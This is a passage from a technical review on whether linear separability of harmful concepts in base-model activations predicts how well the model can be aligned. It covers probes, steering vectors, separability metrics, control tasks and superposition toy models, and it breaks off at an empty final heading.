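# Linear separability of harmful concepts as a predictor of how well a base model can be aligned

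## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Linear separability of harmful concepts is how cleanly a flat boundary divides the internal states a language model produces for harmful text from those it produces for harmless text. Interest in using it to judge models comes mostly from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which found that a model with some toxic text in its training data wrote more toxic text than a model without it, but was the less toxic of the two after both received the same treatment. If this holds in general, the amount of harmful text a base model writes is a poor guide to how it will behave after alignment, and its internal states might be a better one.

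### Models, activations and directions

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it gets, but has not been trained to follow instructions or behave safely. Post-training is everything done afterwards to shape the model's behavior. Common forms are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of replies where the better one is labeled. Li and colleagues also count lighter interventions as post-training, such as adding an instruction to the prompt or adjusting the model's internal states while it writes.

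Those internal states are lists of numbers called activations. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes one activation for each token and passes it to the next layer. An activation is therefore a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Real models have a thousand or more dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose that at the last token, some layer computes (0.2, 1.1) for the harmless sentence "Those people are our neighbors" and (1.9, 1.0) for the toxic sentence "Those people are vermin". The two activations differ almost entirely in their first number. If the same pattern shows up across thousands of other sentences, toxicity corresponds to a direction in activation space, here the horizontal axis.

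A linear probe tests for such a direction. Researchers collect activations for texts with known labels, then fit one weight per dimension and an offset so that the weighted sum plus the offset is positive for toxic text and negative for harmless text. With weights (1, 0) and an offset of −1, the two sentences above score −0.8 and +0.9, so the probe classifies both correctly. Fitting the probe does not change the language model. The simplest measure of separability is the probe's accuracy on texts outside its training set.

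A steering vector uses the same kind of direction to change what the model writes. Adding (−1, 0) to the activations at that layer during writing moves every token toward the harmless side, and the text becomes less toxic if later layers use that first number to select words. Steering also leaves the model's weights unchanged. The vector can be the probe's weights or the difference between the average activations for toxic and harmless text. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) lists two further families of methods: those that find important directions without labels and those that train the vector directly.

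Both tools depend on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent human-understandable features as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are approximately linear, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all are. Judging base models by separability requires only the weak version, but it also requires two assumptions that are not part of the hypothesis. Harm must be one of the linear features, and base models must differ noticeably in how linearly they represent it.

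### Judging a base model by what it writes

The usual evaluation samples several continuations of each prompt and scores them with an automatic classifier, without using the model's activations. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built a test of this kind, *RealToxicityPrompts*, that is still in use. They split 100,000 sentences from web text in half, used the first halves as prompts, and had five models each generate 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, scored every continuation from 0 to 1. The paper reports two measures: expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged across prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or higher. For GPT-2 on harmless prompts, these were 0.51 and 48%.

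This is roughly the right thing to measure for someone who plans to release a base model as it stands, but the classifier is noisy. Gehman and colleagues checked 100 GPT-2 texts by hand and found 80% agreement with the classifier, compared with 88% for human-written documents. They warn that such classifiers overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity or uses African American English. The results also depend on the prompts. A model in its Wikipedia mode was clearly less toxic than the others when it wrote without a prompt, but with harmless prompts it crossed the threshold 44% of the time, close to the rest. The scores also follow no obvious pattern across models. *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, gives the share of toxic continuations on ToxiGen, a test about demographic groups, as 21%, 26%, 21% and 25% for base models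 of 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters.

A more basic problem for a model that will go through post-training is that output toxicity mixes up how readily the model writes toxic text with how well it can tell toxic text from harmless text. Post-training is supposed to change the first and may well rely on the second. A change in the training data can lower both. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that models with heavily filtered pretraining data wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxicity. An evaluation of output alone would rank those models first. Touvron and colleagues remarked in passing that models with less aggressively filtered data needed fewer examples to reach reasonable safety, two years before Li and colleagues tested the same suspicion.

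Base-model behavior does have some predictive value. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gave four base models identical SFT and DPO and measured how often each chose the misaligned option in scenarios about AI conduct. The base models' scores correctly predicted which model would finish best, but not which would finish worst. The model with extra documents about well-behaved AI systems started at 9%, far better than the ordinary model's 45%, and finished best. The model with extra documents about misbehaving AI systems started at 51% but finished better than the ordinary model, which looks like the toxicity reversal in another domain.

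### Alignability

A developer wants to know a base model's alignability, a term from Li and colleagues for how far a given alignment method reduces the model's harmful output for a given loss of general ability. The definition has to include the loss of ability because a model that produces only blank lines is never toxic, but it is useless. Li and colleagues measure general ability by cross-entropy loss, the model's average prediction error on ordinary web text. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, use the probability that the model answers a question correctly.

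A single before-and-after comparison can mislead, since most methods have a strength setting and a model that looks better at one setting may look worse at another. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, insist on this in their own experiments, which delete selected weights: they plot harm against remaining ability over a range of deletions and compare whole curves. (They call a model "separable" when harm falls steeply at little cost. That is a property of weights and behavior, closer to alignability than to the separability of activations.)

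Studies also need to report the size of the reduction separately from the final level of harm. A model whose toxic output falls from 50% to 20% has improved more than one that goes from 40% to 15%, but it is still more toxic. A more toxic base model has more room to improve. Li and colleagues' result is interesting because the model that started out more toxic ended up less toxic than the other, which extra room to improve cannot explain.

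Alignability also differs from how durable the alignment is. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) finds that training moves a model back to its pretrained behavior more easily than away from it. A base model could therefore be easy to detoxify but quickly become toxic again with further training.

### Three claims

Discussions of separability tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The presence claim is that harmful concepts are linearly separable in base models, before any safety training. The steering claim is that separability makes steering work better. The prediction claim is that base models with higher separability can be aligned better than those with lower separability.

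The presence claim has the most direct support. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) fitted simple classifiers to activations at the last token of malicious and ordinary prompts, using five model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy passed 95% after the first few layers and was about the same for base models as for their chat versions. Differences in style may account for part of the accuracy, because the malicious prompts came from three published collections, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the ordinary ones. Accuracy was at chance before the first layer, which the study used as a control, but this doesn't rule out an effect of style, because at that point the last position carries information only about the last token.

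In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), linear probes for harmful prompts only matched a classifier trained on sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of text produced by a separate model). That classifier had no access to the probed model, so high probe accuracy may reflect how easy the texts are to tell apart more than anything special about the model. And if every base model scores above 95%, the scores differ too little to be much use for ranking them.

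For the steering claim there is a theoretical argument. Wolf and colleagues score behavior from −1 (always misaligned) to +1 (always aligned) and prove a lower bound on the score of a steered model:

$$B \ge \tanh(\Delta \lambda r + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0)$$

Here B₀ is the score without steering, r is the steering strength, and λ converts r into a change at the model's final layer. The margin Δ measures how strongly that change separates aligned answers from misaligned ones, so it is a kind of separability. The bound rises roughly linearly at first, then flattens near +1. The 2025 paper *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* reports the same S-shaped response in measured behavior.

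The formula shows how a reversal could happen. Suppose one base model starts at 0.2 with Δλ = 0.5, and another starts at −0.2 with Δλ = 1.5. Both values of Δλ are within the range of 0.1 to 3 that Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments. At r = 1, the guaranteed score is 0.61 for the first model and 0.86 for the second, which started lower. The two bounds cross at about r = 0.4. Actual behavior can lie anywhere above these bounds.

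A second theorem addresses the damage steering does by putting an upper bound on the probability of a correct answer. Near zero, the bound falls with the square of the steering strength, so gentle steering does little damage. In both theorems λ appears only multiplied by r, so a larger λ has the same effect as stronger steering, increasing both alignment and damage. A larger margin, with everything else equal, gives more alignment for the same damage. This is the best theoretical reason to expect separability to matter.

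The inference from probe accuracy to Δ is the proposal's weak point. The theorem concerns how well the model's possible answers are separated at the final layer, along the direction in which steering moves it. A probe usually measures how well input texts are separated, often at an earlier layer. *Belief Dynamics* derives that a probe's weights match the concept's own direction, but only by assuming that different concepts interfere very little. Networks often violate that assumption through superposition: they pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a concept can then be linearly present while the direction researchers recover for it also carries other features that happened to occur in the same examples. Steering along that direction moves those features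 too.

Recognizing harm and producing it may also depend on partly different parts of a model. Orgad and colleagues sharply reduced harmful replies in several chat models by deleting about 0.001% of the weights or less, yet the models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. A probe that detects this recognition may therefore not identify anything that controls whether the model produces harmful content.

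The prediction claim does not follow even if the other two are true. Harm could be nearly equally separable in all base models, so separability would explain none of the differences between them. The steering claim could hold across concepts within one model, for example if toxicity is easier to steer than sarcasm, without helping a developer choose between two base models. SFT and DPO change weights by gradient descent rather than adding a vector to activations, so a theorem about steering does not cover them.

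### What a test of the prediction claim needs

Testing the prediction claim requires several base models that differ in separability, the same post-training for all of them, and a comparison with simpler predictors. Two models are too few, because any measure on which they differ would correctly identify the more alignable one half the time by chance. The post-training must also allow each model the same loss of general ability. Otherwise, a model might seem more alignable only because it was trained more harshly.

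It is easy to neglect comparing separability with simpler predictors. When models differ only in how much toxic text they were trained on, that amount is also a predictor, and the developer knows it without fitting a probe. If separability rises with the amount of toxic text, these models cannot show that separability adds any predictive information. Models that reach similar separability in different ways, or that differ in separability despite similar training data, would be far more informative.

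In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of test this proposal needs, but for performance after fine-tuning rather than alignment. They produced 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model by varying the training objective, the mix of sources and the filtering. They then fine-tuned every variant in the same way and tried to predict which model in each of the 1,225 possible pairs would do better. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, picked the right model in only 33% to 38% of pairs, worse than chance, although it is a good guide when models differ in size. The best single predictor, performance on retrieval-based questions after five worked examples, was right in 70% to 77% of pairs. A classifier that combined five predictors was still wrong on about a quarter of pairs.

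Their outcomes were commonsense reasoning and question answering. For harm, the outcome would be toxicity after post-training, measured at a fixed rise in cross-entropy loss. Separability would have to predict that toxicity better than the base model's output toxicity, its perplexity, and its accuracy at classifying texts as toxic or not when prompted with a few examples.

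## How separability is measured

To compare separability with other predictors, researchers need a separability score for each base model. They can get it from a probe, the distance between two classes of activations, the effect of steering, or the model's output matrix, but these methods do not always give consistent results.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

Li and colleagues started with 8,960 ToxiGen texts that people had labeled as toxic or not. They ran each text through the model and recorded the activations of each attention head, a component inside a layer that gathers information from earlier tokens. They recorded these at the last token because a language model processes text from left to right, so only the last position can reflect the whole text. For each head, they fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, on a random four fifths of the texts and computed its accuracy on the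 remaining 1,792. Their model has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so they fitted 384 probes. Many other studies fit one probe per layer instead.

The held-out texts are essential because a probe has so many weights. Each layer of Llama 2 7B produces 4,096 numbers per token, and in a space that large a flat boundary can separate almost any 1,000 points, even if their labels are random. Perfect accuracy on the training texts is therefore very weak evidence that the concept itself is separable.

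Picking the best head causes a smaller problem of the same kind. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of a score on 1,792 texts is about 0.9 points, so the highest of 384 scores is probably somewhat inflated by chance. Scoring the chosen head on a third, unused set of texts removes this bias. Li and colleagues avoid most of the bias by comparing the average and the whole distribution across heads.

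Accuracy also depends on where the probe draws its boundary. If all the scores are higher on new texts, accuracy drops even though toxic texts still score above harmless ones. AUROC, the probability that a random toxic text scores above a random harmless one, depends only on the ranking. It is also more informative when the data is unbalanced. If 90% of texts are harmless, a classifier that calls everything harmless has 90% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5.

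### Measuring distance instead of errors

Accuracy and AUROC depend on how often the two classes overlap. Other measures compare the distance between the classes with the spread inside each class. The discriminability index d′ does this after projecting every activation onto one line, such as the direction of the probe's weights:

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of toxic and harmless texts on the line, and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. Fisher's ratio uses the same quantities:

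$$F = \frac{(m_+ - m_-)^2}{s_+^2 + s_-^2}$$

On any line, the ratio F is half the square of d′. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the line on which F is largest.

The signal-to-noise ratio in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* needs no line. It divides the squared distance between the class means by the variance within the classes, summed over all dimensions:

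$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_-)}$$

The vectors μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two classes, and each trace (Tr) adds up one class's variances.

If toxic and harmless texts are equally common and form two bell curves on a line, each with a variance of 1, the distance between their means is d′. The best boundary lies halfway between the means and gives an accuracy of Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The AUROC is Φ(d′/√2).

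| Distance between means (d′) | Fisher's ratio | Best accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 84.1% | 0.921 |
| 4 | 8 | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| 6 | 18 | 99.9% | 0.99999 |

Moving the means from 2 to 4 apart adds almost 14 points of accuracy, but moving them from 4 to 6 adds only about 2. On 1,792 held-out texts, that last step cuts the errors from about 41 to 2, and a few dozen wrong labels in the data would hide the improvement. Base models that all score above 95%, like those Zhou and colleagues tested, could therefore differ a lot in the distance between their means. None of these formulas show whether the extra distance affects behavior.

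*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* checks d′ against the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the overlap coefficient, which is the area under both density curves. In the bell-curve example, both can be calculated from the best accuracy, so they saturate when it does.

Measured separability can depend more on the line onto which the activations are projected than on the formula. For example, suppose two classes have means that differ by 2 in each of two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in one dimension and 4 in the other. Along the line through the two means, d′ is about 1 and the best accuracy is 69%. LDA gives more weight to the dimension with the smaller standard deviation, which raises d′ to about 4 and accuracy to 98%.

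*Understanding Unreliability* shows that this happens in practice. Across 36 behaviors, d′ along the difference of means had no significant correlation with d′ along the LDA direction. Some behaviors had fully separated classes along the LDA direction and still differed in d′. This may not be real saturation, because the thesis fitted LDA to 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions and then scored the same activations, which made complete separation close to guaranteed.

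A different weakness of the signal-to-noise ratio is that it shrinks as uninformative dimensions are added. If the means are 4 apart along one dimension and the model has 999 other dimensions of unit variance that carry no information about toxicity, d′ along the useful dimension is 4 but the ratio is 16/2,000, or 0.008. Doubling the number of uninformative dimensions roughly halves the ratio. It is therefore easier to interpret across concepts within one model than across base models of different widths. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant with the same limitation to study how fine-tuning damages safety. It averages activations over all tokens, then divides the distance between class means by the average distance of an activation from its own class mean, without squaring either distance.

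These numbers are all computed from two classes of text. Entanglement is the largest absolute cosine similarity between one concept's direction and any other's, so it also requires directions for the other concepts.

### Steering readouts

A steering readout measures how behavior responds to a change in activations. The usual steering vector is the difference of class means, μ₊ − μ₋. Contrastive activation addition, a common way to build one, uses questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows the target behavior. Researchers append each answer in turn, record the activation at the last token, and average the differences over all questions. Adding the full vector moves the mean of one class onto the mean of the other.

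Estimating a steering vector takes fairly little data. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with a vector computed from 500 pairs for most behaviors. The 150 pairs came from the same 500, which makes the vectors look somewhat more stable than they are.

Steerability is the slope of behavior against steering strength. The thesis measures behavior as the model's raw score for the target answer minus its score for the other answer, averaged over test questions. It computes this average at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fits a straight line to the results. If the average difference is −1 at strength −1, 0.5 at strength 0 and 2 at strength 1, the slope is 1.5. Averages can hide questions on which steering backfires, so the thesis also reports the share of questions where the difference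 moves the wrong way.

Strengths are hard to compare between models because a strength of 1 means adding the whole difference-of-means vector, which is longer when the class means are further apart. Two models that respond identically to an added vector of a given length will have different slopes if the distances between their class means differ. Some correlation between distance and slope could therefore come from the choice of unit alone. Scaling every vector to a fixed fraction of the model's typical activation length would remove that part.

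For toxicity, the most relevant measure of steering is how much output toxicity drops for a given rise in cross-entropy loss. Li and colleagues steer 30 attention heads at strengths of 4, 8 and 12. In their model without added toxic text, this lowered the ToxiGen toxicity score from 41.4 to 36.3, 28.3 and 19.8, while loss rose from 2.60 to 2.63, 2.72 and 2.88. Toxicity therefore fell by roughly 170, 109 and 77 points per unit of loss, though the 170 is imprecise because the loss has only two decimals. Because this ratio falls as strength increases, it is better to compare models at the same rise in loss than by these ratios.

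### The logit lens

The last step of a language model multiplies the final layer's activation by an output matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that matrix to earlier layers. It tests whether the model's own output matrix can already read a concept at a given layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, turns it into an accuracy:

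$$A(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_v \left(W_U \operatorname{norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\right)_v = t_i\right]$$

W_U is the output matrix, h is the activation at layer ℓ, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output matrix, and t is the correct next token. A(ℓ) is the share of the N prompts for which the top-scoring token is t. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", a layer counts as correct if "France" scores highest. This method trains no probe, so the result cannot come from a flexible probe fitting noise.

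The logit lens and a probe can give very different results. Billa tested five kinds of question on Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 26 layers. Logit-lens accuracy was zero for all five up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. A trained logistic regression probe scored above 93% at every layer, including the earliest, where steering had no effect. The early layers therefore contained the information in a form the output matrix could not decode. On geography questions, the gap remained even at the best layer, where the logit lens reached 28% and a small nonlinear network trained on the activations reached 100%.

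Part of the gap comes from applying the final rescaling step to layers it was not trained for. A "tuned lens" corrects for this with a learned adjustment at each layer. In Billa's tests, the tuned lens moved the rise in accuracy two to five layers earlier but did not close the gap.

Toxicity fits this readout poorly because a toxic text has no single correct next token. Li and colleagues use a variant in which they fit a probe on Jigsaw, a dataset of labeled online comments, and list the 50 tokens whose output vectors lie closest to the probe's direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the model trained without 4chan posts and about 11 for the model trained with them. This result is suggestive, but the counts are small and come from one pair of models. Tan and colleagues instead generate text directly from each layer and count how often malicious prompts produce a refusal phrase. That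 works for chat models, but not for most base models, which don't habitually refuse.

### Predicting an outcome with a version of itself

A steering readout is a small alignment trial in which researchers steer the base model and measure how much its behavior improves. Using the result to predict how well steering will work is therefore partly circular, since the predictor and the outcome differ only in the prompts or the steering strength. The readout may still be useful, because a test on 100 prompts can save researchers from running one on 10,000, but it does not explain why steering works better on one base model than on another. The circularity mostly disappears if the outcome is toxicity after SFT or DPO, which work differently from steering.

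A probe measures separability independently of the outcome, since fitting one requires no generated text, toxicity classifier or intervention on the model. Its results could easily be unrelated to alignability, so a correct prediction would be informative. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* also measures the predictor and the outcome separately, computing separation from one half of each dataset and steerability from the other. However, both halves come from the same source, and the steering vector is computed from the same activations as the separation score.

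Li and colleagues choose the 30 heads to steer by their probe accuracy, so their measure of separability is not independent of the steering. A model with a few very accurate heads might steer better because the probe found good places to intervene, and its advantage could shrink if the heads were chosen another way. Their results for prompting, SFT and DPO do not have this problem. The logit lens is partly independent of steering, since it needs no intervention but uses the same output matrix through which steering has to act.

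### Controls for a probe result

High probe accuracy can come from the model, the texts or the probe. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, tests whether the texts alone could explain it. If slurs appear only in the toxic class, this classifier will score well without any language model, and a probe will score well on any network that encodes which words occur. Hartvigsen and colleagues built ToxiGen around implicit hate speech, which should weaken this shortcut but may not remove it. The sentence-embedding classifier that matched the probes in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors* is a stronger control of the same type.

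A bag-of-words score is the same for every base model tested on the same texts, so subtracting it cannot change their ranking. The subtraction can show how little accuracy is left for the models to differ on. It is more useful to compare the models only on texts that the bag-of-words classifier mislabels, such as a harmless sentence about vermin in a barn.

Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can memorize. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify a word's part of speech from its activation, using 45 possible tags. Their control task gives each distinct word a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word appears, so the probe can learn the task only by memorizing words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored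 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as the probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although even the linear probe memorized a great deal.

Selectivity can also reverse a ranking based on accuracy. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy came from making individual words easier to identify. The same thing could happen with two base models whose probes differ by a point or two in accuracy at detecting toxicity.

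*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for rewarding pure memorization and not resembling language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) finds that control accuracy drops substantially on a network with random weights, so it depends on the activations as well as the probe. Subtracting control accuracy may therefore penalize a model for representing words clearly. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number is lower when a probe can learn the labels from few examples, so it can distinguish models whose probes reach the same final accuracy.

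Control tasks rely on repeated inputs, so adapting them to whole texts takes some care. In the original version, a word recurs in the test set with the same random tag, so a probe can score well by memorizing tags. A sentence usually appears only once, so even a probe that memorized every training text would score at chance on new ones. The overview *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) omits this repetition, describing the control only as assigning random labels to inputs. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), accuracy on a three-way task with shuffled labels was between 0.326 and 0.341 for all 13 models, where chance is 0.333. This is a useful check for leaks between training and test data, but it provides almost no information about the probe's capacity.

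A better version ties the random labels to a property the texts share. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that separate successful from failed states in a model's reasoning. Such a probe might succeed just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat the shuffled control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. For ToxiGen, the shared property could be the demographic group a text is about. If texts about some groups are toxic more often than others, shuffling labels within each group would show how much a probe gains from detecting the group alone.

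To check whether a model learned anything relevant, researchers can train the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so a probe can still partly recover the words. When Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network, a probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, 0.3 points below the result for ELMo's second layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports better-than-trivial accuracy for a sentiment probe on a randomly initialized BERT, an older language model. It proposes comparing every probe result with the result from such a network instead of with chance.

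The size of this baseline varies between models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for interpretable features in single dimensions. It tested three models, which scored between 0.60 and 0.68 untrained and between 0.76 and 0.84 after training. Mistral 7B had the highest untrained score, which the paper attributes to its smaller vocabulary. An untrained baseline can therefore change the ranking of base models from different families, unlike a bag-of-words score.

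Random directions are a much weaker control. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) replaces its fitted direction with random ones and reports an AUROC near 0.5 at every layer of six models. The average has to be about 0.5 for any data, because a direction and its reverse are equally likely, and reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3. Only the narrow spread around 0.5 shows that the classes do not differ along most directions, and this does not explain why they differ along the fitted one.

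The same study also applies a more demanding control by testing its direction on data from other sources. The direction is built from matched pairs of prompts, then tested on two unrelated collections, one of evaluation prompts and one of real user conversations, where AUROCs are still 0.7 or more. A direction that only captured the wording of the original pairs would probably fail this test. However, the two collections also differ in topic and format, which could explain some of the success. For toxicity, a cleaner design would fit the probe on ToxiGen and test it on Jigsaw comments, since each dataset would supply both its own toxic and its own harmless examples.

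## Synthetic models of why data might improve separability

Li and colleagues suggest how extra toxic text in pretraining could make toxicity easier to separate. In their account, a concept with little training data shares its direction with unrelated concepts, and more data makes its direction more distinct. Steering along a more distinct direction would then do less damage. They tested the link between the amount of data and the directions in a transformer with only four dimensions.

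### Superposition

In superposition, feature directions must overlap because a layer with M dimensions can have at most M directions at right angles to each other. The overlap does little harm because most features are absent from most texts, and two features that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a network that only compresses and restores its input. The input is a list of feature values, and a feature is active when its value isn't zero. The network multiplies the list by a matrix to get a shorter list, multiplies that by the transposed matrix, adds an offset to each number and replaces negative results with zero. Training makes the output as close to the input as possible. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were active. When they were active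 most of the time, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

Overlap makes it hard to edit one feature without disturbing others. Suppose toxicity has the direction (1, 0) and medicine has the direction (0.8, 0.6), so their overlap is 0.8. If later layers measure each concept by projecting the activation onto that concept's direction, subtracting two units along the toxicity direction also lowers the medicine reading by 1.6. The model might then write worse about medicine. With an overlap of 0.1, the reading would fall by only 0.2.

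Elhage and colleagues also varied the frequency of one of the five features. The other features' directions moved away from it when it was more frequent than they were, and toward it when it was less frequent. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it and stored the remaining four as two opposite pairs. Very thorough filtering could therefore leave a model with no toxicity direction, which is a different problem from having an entangled direction. However, Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which of these results apply to real networks.

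### Entanglement and its lower limit

Li and colleagues write the entanglement of feature i as:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Each v is a unit vector. Its entanglement is 0 if it is orthogonal to all the others, and 1 if it points in the same direction as another or in the opposite direction. Opposite directions count as overlapping because relabeling one feature as its antonym would make the two coincide.

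When a space has more features than dimensions, lowering one feature's entanglement can raise that of others. If three features lie along evenly spaced lines in a plane, the lines meet at 60° and each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines are instead 30° apart and the third is 75° from both, the third feature's entanglement falls to 0.26, but that of the other two rises to 0.87. Extra toxic text could similarly make toxicity easier to steer and some other concept harder to steer.

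The Welch bound limits how low entanglement can go for N features in M dimensions when N is larger than M. To derive it, put all the overlaps v_i · v_j in an N × N matrix. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues sum to N. Because the directions lie in M dimensions, at most M eigenvalues are nonzero, and the squares of M numbers that sum to N add up to at least N²/M. The squared eigenvalues also add up to the sum of all squared entries in the matrix, so:

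$$N + \sum_{i \neq j} (v_i \cdot v_j)^2 \ge \frac{N^2}{M}$$

Subtracting N and dividing by the N(N − 1) off-diagonal entries gives a minimum for the average squared overlap. The largest overlap must be at least the square root of that average:

$$\max_i E_i \ge \sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

For 12 features in 4 dimensions, this is √(8/44), or 0.43. Li and colleagues treat it as a minimum for the average entanglement. The derivation gives it as a minimum for the root mean square, which is close to the average when all the features have similar values.

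### A rare feature in a small transformer

The toy transformer has four layers and a four-dimensional residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Its training data comes from three cyclic Markov chains, each a fixed loop through the same four tokens. For example, one chain could produce A, B, C, D, A and another A, C, B, D, A. After an A, the model has to use earlier tokens to identify the chain. Each chain produces four distinct sequences, and Li and colleagues count each sequence as a feature, for a total of 12. They made one chain rarer than the others by varying amounts, trained ten transformers with different random seeds on each dataset, and used linear probes to find the feature directions.

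The average entanglement of the common features was about 0.8. The rare chain's features were more entangled than that when they had little data, and their entanglement fell toward the average as their data increased. This supports the idea that a shortage of data causes entanglement. It doesn't show that a feature with more data than the others ends up less entangled, because the experiment never gave the rare features more data than the common ones. The analogy with toxicity therefore holds only if toxic text is scarcer in ordinary pretraining data than text about other concepts.

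The level of 0.8 is also surprisingly high. The transformer couldn't have reached the Welch bound of 0.43, because Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) note in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that N directions in M dimensions can only meet the bound if N is at most M(M + 1)/2, which is 10 for four dimensions. But it could have reached 0.5. The vectors with two entries of ±1/√2 and two zeros, counting each opposite pair once, give 12 directions, each with an entanglement of exactly 0.5. Twelve random directions in four dimensions have an average entanglement of about 0.84, so by this measure the trained transformer is barely better than chance.

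One possible reason is that the 12 sequences never occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that when features that never occur together had to share space, training tended to give them opposite directions, where they interfere least. But opposite directions have an entanglement of 1, so high entanglement can reflect an arrangement that works well for the network.

A larger toy model gives better support for the link between frequency and overlap. Liu and colleagues trained networks like the one that produced the pentagon, but with 1,000 features of decreasing frequency and 10 to 100 dimensions. They adjusted the training so that the networks stored nearly all the features. The most frequent features had overlaps close to the Welch value, while rarer ones overlapped more. In a network with M dimensions, roughly M²/2 features were well separated.

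### From four dimensions to a thousand

These experiments show a possible mechanism, but not how large its effect is in a language model. With many features, the Welch bound approaches 1/√M, where M is the number of dimensions. This is 0.5 for four dimensions and 0.03 for 1,024, the width Li and colleagues give for their language models. If the M²/2 pattern also held at that width, about 500,000 features could have nearly separate directions. Toxicity might easily be common enough to be one of them, even in filtered text. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so the actual bound can't be calculated.

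Liu and colleagues also measured overlaps in the output matrices of four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/M, where M is the model's width. Although these overlaps are between tokens rather than concepts such as toxicity, they suggest that wider models have less overlap for purely geometric reasons. If so, differences in entanglement between base models of different widths would partly reflect width itself.

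Toxicity is also less isolated than a sequence in the toy data. It often occurs with insults and profanity, and correlated features can end up with similar directions when a model has too few dimensions to keep them separate. The definition would count this overlap as entanglement and would treat an overlap with medicine the same way. Few developers would mind if detoxifying a model also made it swear less, but an overlap with medicine would be much worse.

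The toy experiment also did not include alignment. Li and colleagues did not steer the small transformer, so they did not test whether its less entangled features were easier to change without side effects.

### What a separability score detects

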